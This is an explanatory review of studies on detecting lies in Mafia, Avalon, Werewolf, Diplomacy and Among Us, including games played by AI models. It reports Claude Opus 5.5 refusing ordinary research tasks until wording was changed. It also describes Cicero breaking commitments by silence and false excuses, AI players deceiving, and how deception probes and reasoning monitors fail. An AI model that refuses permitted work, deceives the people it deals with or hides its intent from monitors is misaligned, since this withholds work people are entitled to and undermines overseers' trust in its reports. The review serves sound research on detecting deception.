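Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, recruited 460 people online to play Mafia by text and analysed 44 of the games. A typical game had about ten players, two of them in the Mafia, and the players had two and a half minutes each day to talk and vote. The researchers trained three programs to judge players from what they wrote:

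- One version of BERT read only the player's own messages.
- Another version of BERT read each message together with the conversation before it, and estimated whether a Mafia member had written it. The player's score was the average over all their messages.
- GPT-2, an early language model, learned to write messages as a Mafia member or an ordinary player ("bystander") would. The researchers then checked which role made the player's real messages more probable.

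GPT-2's estimate follows Bayes' rule, where M means that the player is in the Mafia, B that they are a bystander, and C is what they wrote:

P(M | C) = P(M) × P(C | M) / [P(M) × P(C | M) + P(B) × P(C | B)]

If a fifth of the players are in the Mafia, and a Mafia member would be twice as likely as a bystander to write a certain player's messages, the probability that this player is in the Mafia is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%.

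The researchers trained the programs on 39 games and tested them on the other five. In those five games, 39 players wrote something, and ten of them were in the Mafia. Each program labelled its ten strongest suspects as Mafia.

| Method | Mafia members among the ten suspects | Accuracy | Players ranked above a Mafia member, average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 on average | 0.62 | 3.4 |
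| BERT, player's own messages | 4 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| BERT, with earlier conversation | 5 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2, with earlier conversation | 5 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| Always "bystander" | None | 0.74 | Not applicable |

The two best programs found half of the Mafia and wrongly accused five bystanders. Calling everyone a bystander would have been just as accurate, since 29 of the 39 players were bystanders. The ranking is better evidence that the programs had learned something. Bystanders have to choose one person to vote out, so a list with the Mafia near the top would help them even if many of the labels were wrong. But the evaluation included only ten Mafia members, so one more or one fewer correct guess would have changed the scores noticeably.

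To see what GPT-2 had learned, Ibraheem and colleagues labelled some features of the messages by hand. In five of the training games, Mafia members both mentioned other players and proposed eliminating someone about twice as often as bystanders did, and they never expressed confusion. In one of the evaluation games, GPT-2 gave a bystander a 98% probability of being in the Mafia. This player kept mentioning and accusing others, as honest players also do when trying to find the Mafia.

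Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares how well language models and people deceive others in social deduction games. In one example, a language model had to name the two Mafia members, who were Stevie and River, but it named River and Elliot. The model explained that Elliot kept pointing to two other players as possible Mafia, perhaps to deflect suspicion from himself and his partner. This explanation sounds reasonable, but it would fit almost any active player.

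### Why eliminations change the odds

In *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, Yoo and Kim (2024) used general language models to find the Mafia in games between people. The models read the conversation up to a certain day of the game and then named suspects. According to Clay and colleagues, this worked better than models like BERT.

This kind of score depends on the day, because players leave during the game. The table shows how often random guessing would succeed in a game that starts with ten players and two Mafia members.

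| Situation | Players left | Mafia left | One guess is right | All remaining Mafia named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Two bystanders eliminated | 8 | 2 | 25% | 3.6% |
| Four bystanders eliminated | 6 | 2 | 33% | 6.7% |
| One bystander and one Mafia member eliminated | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A program that guesses at random in Mafia can become more accurate as players are eliminated. It might name one suspect correctly in 20% of games on the first day and 33% on the third without learning anything from the conversation. To show that a program is learning, researchers would have to compare its score with chance separately for each day and number of remaining Mafia members.

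Eliminations also affect how much each player writes. The Mafia normally kill bystanders at night, so bystanders tend to have less time to talk. In Ibraheem and colleagues' games, 69 of the 72 players who wrote nothing were bystanders. The first victim left before the first day's discussion, which could account for up to 44 of them. The researchers excluded silent players from the evaluation for this reason, but a bystander who died on the second night would still have written less than a Mafia member who survived to the end. A program could use this difference without learning anything about how liars write.

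In Avalon, nobody leaves during the game, so with two evil players out of six, a single random guess at who is evil is right a third of the time in every round.

### Finding evil players in Avalon

Stepputtis and colleagues tested three language models on six of their 20 Avalon games. The models read the chat, a written record of the votes and missions, or both, and had to label each player as good, evil or Merlin. For comparison, three people who had not taken part in a game read its log and did the same task.

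The scores below are for models that read the game from the beginning, averaged over ten runs.

| Reader | Material | F1 for evil players |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | Votes and missions | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | Both | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | Both | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | Both | 0.22 |
| People | Both | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did much better than chance when it could read the chat, but worse than people. It gained almost nothing from the votes and missions alone. GPT-4 may have been bad at reasoning from votes, so this result doesn't show that they reveal little about a player's side. After training on the other 14 games, GPT-3.5's score for finding evil players fell to 0.41.

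These models date from 2023 and newer ones have long since surpassed them, so the gap between GPT-4 and people is now mainly of historical interest. The test was also small, with only 12 evil players in the six games. GPT-4 did better in a set of Werewolf games, with an F1 of 0.66 for evil players. Stepputtis and colleagues think this was because those games were shorter, with about 64 messages each compared with 119 in Avalon.

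Spotting a liar can also be dangerous. In the 20 Avalon games, evil players who lied more often were significantly more likely to identify Merlin. The researchers suggest that Merlin gives himself away by trying to counter their lies. A program that helped Merlin expose every lie might therefore help the evil side win.

### Marking the deceptive messages

Clay and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, whether each of the 2,384 messages from the same 20 games was true or deceptive. They gave it each message once alone and once with everything the players had written before it.

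Including the earlier dialogue raised balanced accuracy only from 0.520 to 0.525. Accuracy rose more, from 0.378 to 0.695, and the researchers conclude that context improves the detection of deception. But only 18% of the messages were deceptive, so a program that always answered "true" would have an accuracy of 0.820.

The two measures together show what changed. Let r be the share of deceptive messages that Gemini caught and s the share of true messages it classified correctly. Then:

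accuracy = 0.18r + 0.82s

balanced accuracy = (r + s) / 2

For messages without context, r + s = 2 × 0.520 = 1.040, so s = 1.040 − r. Putting this into the formula for accuracy gives:

0.18r + 0.82 × (1.040 − r) = 0.378

0.853 − 0.64r = 0.378

r ≈ 0.74 and s ≈ 0.30

The same calculation for messages with context gives r ≈ 0.26 and s ≈ 0.79.

| | Message alone | With earlier dialogue | Always "true" |
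|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.378 | 0.695 | 0.820 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Deceptive messages caught | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| True messages classified correctly | 30% | 79% | 100% |
| Messages flagged | about 1,690 | about 520 | 0 |
| Precision | about 0.19 | about 0.21 | undefined |

These estimates also match the precision averaged over both classes that Clay and colleagues report, 0.514 without context and 0.521 with it. Gemini's accuracy rose because it answered "true" much more often, which is usually the right answer in this data. It caught far fewer lies, and its flags were hardly more reliable. A flagged message was deceptive about 21% of the time, compared with 18% for a message picked at random.

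The researchers noticed that Gemini had become worse at identifying deceptive messages. They suggest that the earlier dialogue, which was mostly true, may have pushed it towards answering "true". The small rise in balanced accuracy could easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

They also tried five versions of the instructions on a sample of 240 true and 240 deceptive messages, each shown with the earlier dialogue. Because the sample was balanced, a program could not improve its accuracy by favouring one answer. Accuracies ranged from 0.506 to 0.548. Random guessing would score between about 0.455 and 0.545 in 95% of samples this size, so only the best versions were outside that range, and only slightly. Four of the five versions included an example of a deceptive message, which Gemini had written after reading all the deceptive messages in the test data. This could have given those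 versions an unfair advantage, but any advantage was evidently small.

The smaller models did no better. When Clay and colleagues gave three trained classifiers the messages alone, all three answered "true" every time. One of them, ModernBERT, switched to answering "deceptive" every time when the researchers laid out the instructions as they had for Gemini, and its accuracy fell to 0.180. Some of the published figures for these classifiers must be wrong. RoBERTa, for instance, is listed with a balanced accuracy of 0.486 in one test, but a program that always answers "true" scores exactly 0.5.

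The number of lies Gemini caught reflects how readily it answers "deceptive" more than how well it recognises deception, as with Llama in the Diplomacy comparison. People aren't much better at this task, judging by the Diplomacy players' balanced accuracy of about 0.57, although the games and labels were different.

### Training on tactics and beliefs

Researchers can train a model to work out what each player is trying to do before asking it for a verdict. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AVCORP* with 250 games of simplified Avalon. Each game had three good players and two evil ones, with no Merlin. One good player, the Investigator, tried to identify the evil players.

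Language models wrote all of the dialogue. A program first assigned the roles, then fixed the mission results and generated the teams and votes. In each round, every player except the Investigator got one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking, accusing the accuser or lying outright. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a conversation to fit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better one, usually GPT-5.2's. The tactic labels therefore record what a model was told to write, not how a person lies when trying to win.

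The games also include the Investigator's reasoning after each round, which GPT-5.4 wrote without knowing the roles. It has the following parts:

- For each other player, it gives one explanation of their behaviour if they are good and another if they are evil.
- It rates how suspicious each player is, on a scale with five levels.
- It describes what each player seems to believe.
- For strong suspects, it also describes what they want the Investigator to believe.
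- It ends with a statement to the group and the names of the suspected evil players.

Suppose that after a mission fails, an evil player says there isn't enough evidence to blame anyone. The player knows who sabotaged the mission but wants to keep the Investigator uncertain and delay an accusation. A detector that considers what the player may know and want can flag the player as suspicious even if the statement is true.

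Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 225 of the games. They first trained it to imitate the written reasoning, then had it produce 16 answers for each case and rewarded the better ones, such as those that named the right players. Some versions also learned to identify each player's tactic. They tested the detectors on the other 25 games, where the Investigator had to name exactly the two evil players out of four.

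| Detector | Correct pairs in 25 machine-written games |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 or 12, depending on the instructions |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |

Training let a small model match or beat much larger ones on this test. But only the small model had the advantage of being trained on 225 games that the same programs had written in the same way. A difference of two games out of 25 is also too small to rank the best detectors. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to answer in 16 of the games, and completed them only after Saad and colleagues removed words such as "reasoning trace" from its instructions.

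The researchers ran the four larger models only on these machine-written games, so the results don't show how well such models would detect lies told by people. They did test Qwen3-8B on the 20 human games from Stepputtis and colleagues. In those games, the Investigator had five other players to choose from, so random guessing would identify the right pair in about two of the 20.

| Detector | Correct pairs in 20 human games | Players named per round | Precision | Recall | F1 over all rounds |
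|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning only | 8 | 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Untrained, reasoning and tactics | 4 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Trained version that did best on machine-written games | 7 | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Naming all five players every time | 0 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The trained detectors' F1 scores over all rounds were between 0.53 and 0.62, hardly better on average than accusing everybody, which gives 0.57 because two of the five candidates are evil. Every trained detector did score higher than the untrained model, as Saad and colleagues emphasise, but the untrained model accused too few players, and a detector can raise its F1 by accusing more.

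Some of what they learned still carried over to human games. The version in the table was right for 53% of the players it named, compared with 40% for random naming. It also named the right pair in seven games, compared with four for the untrained model given the same kind of instructions. But the versions that learned only the reasoning, without the tactics, averaged seven correct pairs after full training, while the untrained model found eight.

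The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as training. The untrained model that had found eight pairs found only one when given a shorter prompt, which had less guidance on weighing the evidence and didn't specify how many players to name. With the same short prompt, the average for the fully trained versions fell from 6.6 pairs to 3.4.

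## Are lies told by AI players harder to detect?

Researchers have not shown that AI players' lies are harder to detect than people's. In one study, a program found fewer Mafia members in games between language models than in games between people, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Researchers can also sometimes read an AI player's plans, its private reasoning or the activity inside the model, which is evidence they don't have for human players.

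### How Cicero could break its word without lying

Bakhtin and colleagues used about 12.9 million messages from human games to teach Cicero to fit its messages to its moves. Programs labelled each message with an *intent*, the orders that the sender and receiver would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. During a game, according to Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the language model wrote several possible messages for the current intent. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, did not fit the intent or would not help Cicero.

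*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. He says Cicero generally did not lie about what it was doing, because players who lie often lose the trust of others.

But Cicero's plans could change. The Decoder reports that it recalculated its intended moves every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest ones when the turn ended. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to support England's attack on the Ruhr and says so. Italy then makes a better offer, and Cicero decides to attack Belgium instead. The message to England was not a lie, because it matched Cicero's plan at the time, but Cicero has broken a commitment.

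An honest player could still warn England, but Cicero's filters often prevented it from doing so. Zijlstra explains that once Cicero had decided to attack a player, all the possible messages were honest about the attack, and the filters rejected them because they would have hurt Cicero. England therefore heard nothing and kept believing the old promise. This is deception by omission, even though each part of the program worked as its designers intended.

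After such a silence, Cicero often opened the next turn with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time." Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who often say the same after going quiet. The excuse worked well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. The excuse was false, but comparing it with Cicero's orders would not have exposed it.

Peter Park and colleagues, who surveyed cases of AI deception in 2023, describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany should invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues call this premeditated and reject the explanation that Cicero only changed its mind, because it had made the plan with Germany before it made the promise.

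Cicero's plan could in theory have changed before the message to England and changed back afterwards. Researchers could check this by looking at Cicero's intent at the time of the message. They can't do this with a human player, but they can record Cicero's intents, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did to measure persuasion.

### Cicero against people

In each of Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of the games. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs, and tried to guess which. They had ten minutes to talk before each turn. They marked the messages they sent as true, false or neutral, and the messages they received as true or false. Cicero's messages had no labels from the sender, so the automatic count of broken commitments is the only measure that covers both people and Cicero.

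The 27,665 messages break down as follows, with small differences between the published totals.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Sender admitted a lie | Receiver suspected a lie | Detector flagged a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | Not recorded | 63 (1.2%) |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | Not recorded | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.8%) |
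| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | Not recorded | Not recorded | 77 (0.6%) |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report admitted lies to Cicero as 3.7% of all the messages people sent, and admitted lies to other people as 0.6%. The rates in the table are higher because each is a share of only the messages sent to that kind of receiver. By the table's rates, people still lied more often to Cicero, but less than three times as often, compared with six times by the paper's rates.

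Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did, and false alarms probably don't explain the difference. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of everyone's honest messages, as in the sample that experts checked, subtracting these would leave about 1.1% for people writing to each other and 0.4% for Cicero writing to people, a larger relative gap than before. But the parser may make more mistakes with human messages, which could exaggerate people's rate.

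Players nevertheless suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as messages from other humans. Their suspicions were a poor guide to lying. Only five of the 162 human messages they suspected were lies that the sender admitted, and 162 messages chosen at random would have included about three. Players did not suspect the other 40 admitted lies.

People may have distrusted Cicero because they recognised it as a program. Their guesses about who was Cicero had an average F1 of 0.58 after the first turn, which rose to 0.81 by the end of the game. Cicero also sometimes contradicted itself, as Meta acknowledges, and a confused message can look dishonest. Whatever the reason, Cicero's attempts to get a person to change a move succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for attempts by other people.

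These games can't show whether Cicero's lies were harder to spot, since nobody knows which of its messages were lies. But a lie detector would have offered limited protection against Cicero, because it won most of the games while breaking few promises.

### Mafia games between language models

*Hidden in Plain Text* compared 35 games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 of the human games that Ibraheem and colleagues collected. The GPT-4o games had ten players, two of them Mafia. As in the human games, players could speak whenever they liked during the day. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to a certain day and named two suspects. Both models, made by OpenAI, are now well behind the best available.

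The table shows how often the detector named at least one Mafia member, and how often it named both.

| Transcript up to | At least one, GPT-4o games | At least one, human games | Both, GPT-4o games | Both, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0 | 3 |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 3 | 3 |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 4 | 4 |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 | 1 |
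| All days | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) | 9 (8%) | 11 (13%) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% | 2% | 3% |

The sample is too small to support the paper's conclusion that language models deceive better than people in this kind of game. Even if every transcript were a separate game, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in how often the detector found at least one Mafia member would run from about 8 percentage points against the models to 20 in their favour. The true uncertainty is greater, because the same game appears in the table up to four times. On day 4 the detector did better on the GPT-4o games, although only 17 games lasted that long.

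A real difference could also have causes other than better lying. GPT-4o players wrote about 270 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, while people wrote about 73 messages, averaging six words. The detector therefore had to search roughly 29,500 words per game for evidence of lying, compared with 430 for people, or about 70 times as much text.

The researchers rejected this explanation because the detector did better when it read more days of the game. But guessing also gets easier as players are eliminated. In a ten-player game, a random guesser who ruled out the Mafia's night victims would name at least one Mafia member 42% of the time on day 2 and 52% on day 4. The detector's scores rose faster than this, so the later conversations or votes probably helped it. The extra words may still have hurt its scores, which might have been higher on shorter versions of the same conversations.

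How easily a Mafia member can be detected also depends on how the bystanders write. If GPT-4o bystanders wrote long, vague messages about watching quiet players, a Mafia member could blend in by doing the same, without being a skilled liar. A fairer comparison would put people and language models in the same games, assign them roles at random, limit everyone to messages of similar length, and see which Mafia members the detector missed.

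### Separating the liar from the listener

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), Costa and Vicente use a smaller game, Mini-Mafia, to measure the players' contributions separately. It has one Mafia member, one detective and two villagers. During the only night, the Mafia member kills a villager and the detective learns who the Mafia member is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote. The detective and the Mafia member normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

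The researchers model the Mafia's probability of winning, p, as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m measures how well the Mafia member deceives, d how well the detective passes on the truth, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m − d is −1, meaning the detective is more convincing, the Mafia wins 27% of games against a villager with v = 1 and 12% against one with v = 2. If v is 0, the villager votes at random and the Mafia wins half the time.

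Costa and Vicente call v the ability to detect, but in their formula it is closer to how strongly a villager responds to arguments. If the Mafia member is more convincing than the detective, so that m − d is +1, raising v from 1 to 2 *increases* the Mafia's chances from 73% to 88%, because the villager is swayed more by the liar's better argument.

The study tested ten models in 14,000 games. As villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, about the same as tossing a coin. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was inclined to believe the detective, then voted against her. Part of the difference between models came from how they played the detective. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of its games, whereas Llama 3.1 8B kept its role hidden throughout 69.9% of its own. Detectives also gained about seven percentage points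 when they spoke last.

The formula predicted results for combinations of models that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, with a squared error 77% lower than always predicting 50%. It was least accurate where it gave the Mafia a high chance of winning. The results come from a very simple game in which one player knows the whole truth, so the scores may not carry over to full Mafia or Diplomacy. But they show why a low detection rate alone can't establish that the liars were good, since a lie that fails when a detective speaks plainly to Grok 3 Mini may succeed when Claude Sonnet 4 is listening.

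### Asking AI players to label their own lies

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had eight AI players play Werewolf and label every statement. The speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the truth, diverted attention or made something up. The other players then judged it. This method resembles the one Peskov and colleagues used with human Diplomacy players, and it avoids treating everything a Werewolf says as a lie.

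But the speakers used the label so freely that it hardly separated the two sides. In the published counts, Werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), and ordinary Villagers marked 107 of 150 (71%). According to the paper, honest players often counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. The paper's summary gives a much lower figure for Werewolves, 31%, and refers to 7,320 statements, while the detailed results cover 324. This makes it hard to know how often the Werewolves really deceived.

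The detection scores have a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues report a precision of about 0.72 and describe the players as cautious but accurate. Adding up their counts for all the observers gives these results:

| | Speaker said "deceptive" | Speaker said "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Observer said "deceptive" | 702 | 213 |
| Observer said "honest" | 526 | 270 |

Precision from these counts is 0.77, but a player who called everything deceptive would have had a precision of 0.72, because 72% of the judgments were about statements the speaker had marked as deceptive. Recall is 0.57, and balanced accuracy is also about 0.57, which is slightly better than chance. People in Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy games had almost the same balanced accuracy, though on a different kind of label.

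The paper also says that players flagged invented claims more reliably than omissions, but its table shows the opposite. On average, 40% of observers flagged inventions, 58% flagged omissions, and 51% flagged statements that the speaker considered honest. If these figures are right, the AI players were less suspicious of inventions than of honest statements.

### Which tells survive in machine-written Werewolf

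A detector might do better by looking for habits in how AI players write. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such habits in 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 language models.

They first had to deal with differences between roles. A seer, who can check one player's identity each night, talks about the results, while a villager has none to report. A simple classifier could distinguish the good side's special roles from its ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, and the whole wolf side from the whole good side with 85.7% accuracy. A high score at telling the two sides apart may therefore have little to do with deception.

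The researchers therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for each statement's length and the model that wrote it. They counted words from 12 lists and calculated how many more of these words the wolves used per 100 words.

| Supposed tell | Wolves compared with villagers | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Words of certainty | +0.074 | Yes |
| Words of uncertainty | +0.072 | Yes |
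| References to other players | +0.147 | Yes |
| References to oneself | +0.036 | Yes |
| Aggressive words | −0.122 | Yes, wolves used fewer |
| Emotional emphasis | +0.139 | No, it depended on one word |
| Negation | +0.015 | No, it appeared only when special roles were included |
| Defensive words | −0.004 | No difference in either comparison |

Almost all of the difference in emotional emphasis came from one common word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the difference fell from +0.139 to +0.002. The word doesn't always signal emotion. One wolf used it to argue that two matching reports were "too much of a coincidence". A single common word can therefore lead a word-list analysis to a convincing psychological finding.

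The remaining tells are also small. Wolves used about one extra word of certainty in every 1,350 words (0.074 per 100), and the game cut off each speech at 240 Chinese characters. Wolves also scored higher on uncertainty, so a player can't simply treat confident or hesitant speech as a warning.

People who read whole statements noticed differences that the word counts had missed. Three raters, who did not know the speakers' roles, scored 392 statements from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour. Wolves scored 0.42 higher for explaining themselves too much and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. They also scored somewhat higher for emotional emphasis and focusing on themselves. Raters found no clear difference in unsupported certainty, although the count of certainty words had shown one.

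Cui and colleagues then gave five language models single statements, half from wolves and half from villagers, along with two labelled examples from each side. The models identified the correct side between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time. Gemini did much worse on human Avalon messages in Clay and colleagues' test, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.52. The comparison counts against the idea that AI players always blend in better, but it doesn't prove that machine-written deception is easier to detect, because the games, languages and labels differ. Cui and colleagues' labels come from roles, and nobody checked whether any statement was false.

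In another test, the researchers gave six models the same public conversation and changed only the private instructions. The models used more words expressing certainty when told they were wolves who should speak as villagers than when told they were villagers. Either knowing they were wolves or being told to imitate villagers may have caused the difference, and the test can't separate the two because the researchers changed both at once.

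### Reading a player's private reasoning

Researchers can often read an AI player's private reasoning as well as its public messages, because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A game can keep this text hidden from the other players. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a Werewolf notes privately that Emma is defending it and is probably a Villager, then says publicly that Raj's hesitation is suspicious. The public statement alone could be a sincere opinion, but the private note shows that the speaker knows more than it admits.

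Private reasoning can also reveal mistakes. In a test game for *Hidden in Plain Text*, a GPT-4o player in the Mafia had to choose a night victim. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken this for the daytime vote, because the instructions for the two votes used similar words. Anyone who saw only the vote might have looked for a strategy behind it.

But the written reasoning may not reveal an intent to deceive. A model can mislead without first writing that it intends to, and a model that expects someone to read its notes could learn to leave that intent out. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of deception inside the model.

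### Probing a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h values are the activations, the w values are the weights, and b is a constant. Researchers use examples of honest and deceptive text to choose weights that give deceptive text a higher score s. They flag any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

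Researchers have tried this in Among Us, a video game in which most players are Crewmates with tasks to complete and a few are Impostors who kill the Crewmates. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version played entirely in text. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used linear probes and *sparse autoencoders* on models playing such a version. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that may be easier to interpret.

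Among Us poses the same problem as Mafia, because a probe may learn to detect Impostors instead of lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test set of 6,464 statements designed to separate a player's role from lying. It includes true statements by Impostors and lies by Crewmates, as well as the more usual combinations. A probe that detects only roles would flag the Impostors' true statements and miss the Crewmates' lies.

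The test set also has limits. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 Crewmate lies by having models replay a situation with an instruction to state a particular falsehood. A lie told on instruction may look different inside the model from one told to win. Another language model decided which statements were false. The researchers also left out statements that were misleading but contained no false claim. Such statements may be the most common kind of deception, since *Lies We Can See* cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger (2026) that language models in Among Us mostly equivocate rather than lie outright.

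Tests outside games show that a probe can score well overall but miss many deceptive cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use software tools under pressure. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

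Suppose these rates applied to 1,000 Diplomacy messages, 50 of them lies.

| False-alarm rate | Lies caught | Honest messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 28 | 19 | about 0.60 |
| 1% | about 9 | about 10 | about 0.50 |

Even with a nearly perfect AUROC, 40% to 50% of the warnings would be wrong. The example is only a rough guide, because *AgentDecept* counted deceptive cases per task and false alarms per turn.

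Probes can also fail when the style of the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but performance collapsed when the same kind of content appeared in a different style. Training on varied styles brought the AUROC back to about 0.98, even for styles the probe had not seen. Probes trained on one subject still failed to transfer to others. A probe for Diplomacy would therefore probably need examples from Diplomacy in many styles, since an AI player can be told to sound like a cheerful beginner or a blunt veteran.

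Reading an opponent's activations also requires access to the opponent's model. A researcher who runs the game can have this access, but a player who meets an unknown program online usually can't. *AgentDecept* avoided this problem by feeding transcripts produced by Gemini into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that model instead. An advisor could do the same with any opponent's messages, including a person's. But the activations would show how the advisor's own model processes the messages, and would contain no information about the opponent's plans beyond what is in the text.

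## How reliable are the reported results?

CTRL-D is almost certainly more precise than the Llama baselines it was compared with, but its actual precision is uncertain. The reported precision of 95% is based on only 20 flagged messages, and precision would be lower in games where people lie less. There is even less evidence on how well detectors work with new players, in other games, or against liars who know what the detector looks for.

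### Nineteen right out of twenty

In its first test, CTRL-D read 1,000 messages, flagged 20 and was right about 19. A detector that is right 85% of the time in the long run would do at least this well in about 18% of tests with 20 flags, so the true figure could easily be 85%. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true values that fit a result reasonably well. For small counts, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

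[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed precision (0.95), n is the number of flags (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson interval for precision is 76% to 99%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 85% to 105%, but precision can't exceed 100%, and the lower limit is too optimistic. For recall, where CTRL-D caught 19 of 80 lies, the Wilson interval is 16% to 34%.

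These intervals are calculated as if every message were separate evidence, but messages from one conversation often belong to the same plot. If Russia sends Turkey four messages about one false plan, a detector that catches the first will probably catch some of the others. If the 20 flags carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the lower end of the interval for precision would fall to about 66%.

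The ranking of the detectors is much more reliable than the exact figures. Llama's direct judgment was right about 43 of the 455 messages it flagged, and the interval for its precision is 7% to 12%. Clustering would have to be extreme to close the gap between the detectors.

### When lies are rarer

The test messages included an unusually large share of lies, 8%. To estimate CTRL-D's precision at another base rate b, one needs its recall r and its false-alarm rate f, the share of true messages that it flags:

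precision = b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

CTRL-D's recall was 19/80, or 0.2375. It raised one false alarm among 920 true messages, so f = 1/920, or about 0.0011. At a base rate of 5%, this gives:

0.05 × 0.2375 / (0.05 × 0.2375 + 0.95 × 0.0011) ≈ 0.92

The least reliable number is f, because it depends on a single message. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.02% to 0.61%, a thirtyfold range. The last column of the table shows how this uncertainty affects precision if recall stays the same.

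| Share of lies | Lies caught per 10,000 messages | Honest messages flagged | Precision | Range from the uncertainty in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 190 | 10 | 95% | 77% to 99% |
| 5% | 119 | 10 | 92% | 67% to 98% |
| 2% | 48 | 11 | 82% | 44% to 96% |
| 1% | 24 | 11 | 69% | 28% to 93% |

If CTRL-D had flagged one more honest message in the test, the estimate at a 1% base rate would drop from 69% to 52%.

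The lower rows are realistic. In the games with Cicero that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, players admitted to lying in 2.0% of the messages they sent to other people, and the experts found lies in 0.6% of the messages they checked. The calculation also assumes that CTRL-D's error rates would stay the same in such games, but they might not, because people who lie rarely may lie in different situations from people who lie often.

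### How many flags were there in the second test?

Reviewers confirmed 72.7% of CTRL-D's flags on Meta's games. *Should I Trust You?* doesn't give the number of flags, but if there were fewer than 128, the number must be a multiple of 11. For example, reviewers could have confirmed 8 out of 11, 16 out of 22 or 24 out of 33.

Llama's figures narrow the possible counts further. In alignment judgment, Llama flagged 6.6% of messages with a precision of 0.282, while CTRL-D flagged 1.4%. Suppose both detectors read the same messages and reviewers checked every flag. If CTRL-D had raised 11 flags, Llama would have raised between 50 and 54, and none of those totals can produce a precision of 0.282. The smallest counts that fit are 16 correct flags out of 22 for CTRL-D and 29 out of 103 for Llama, from about 1,560 messages.

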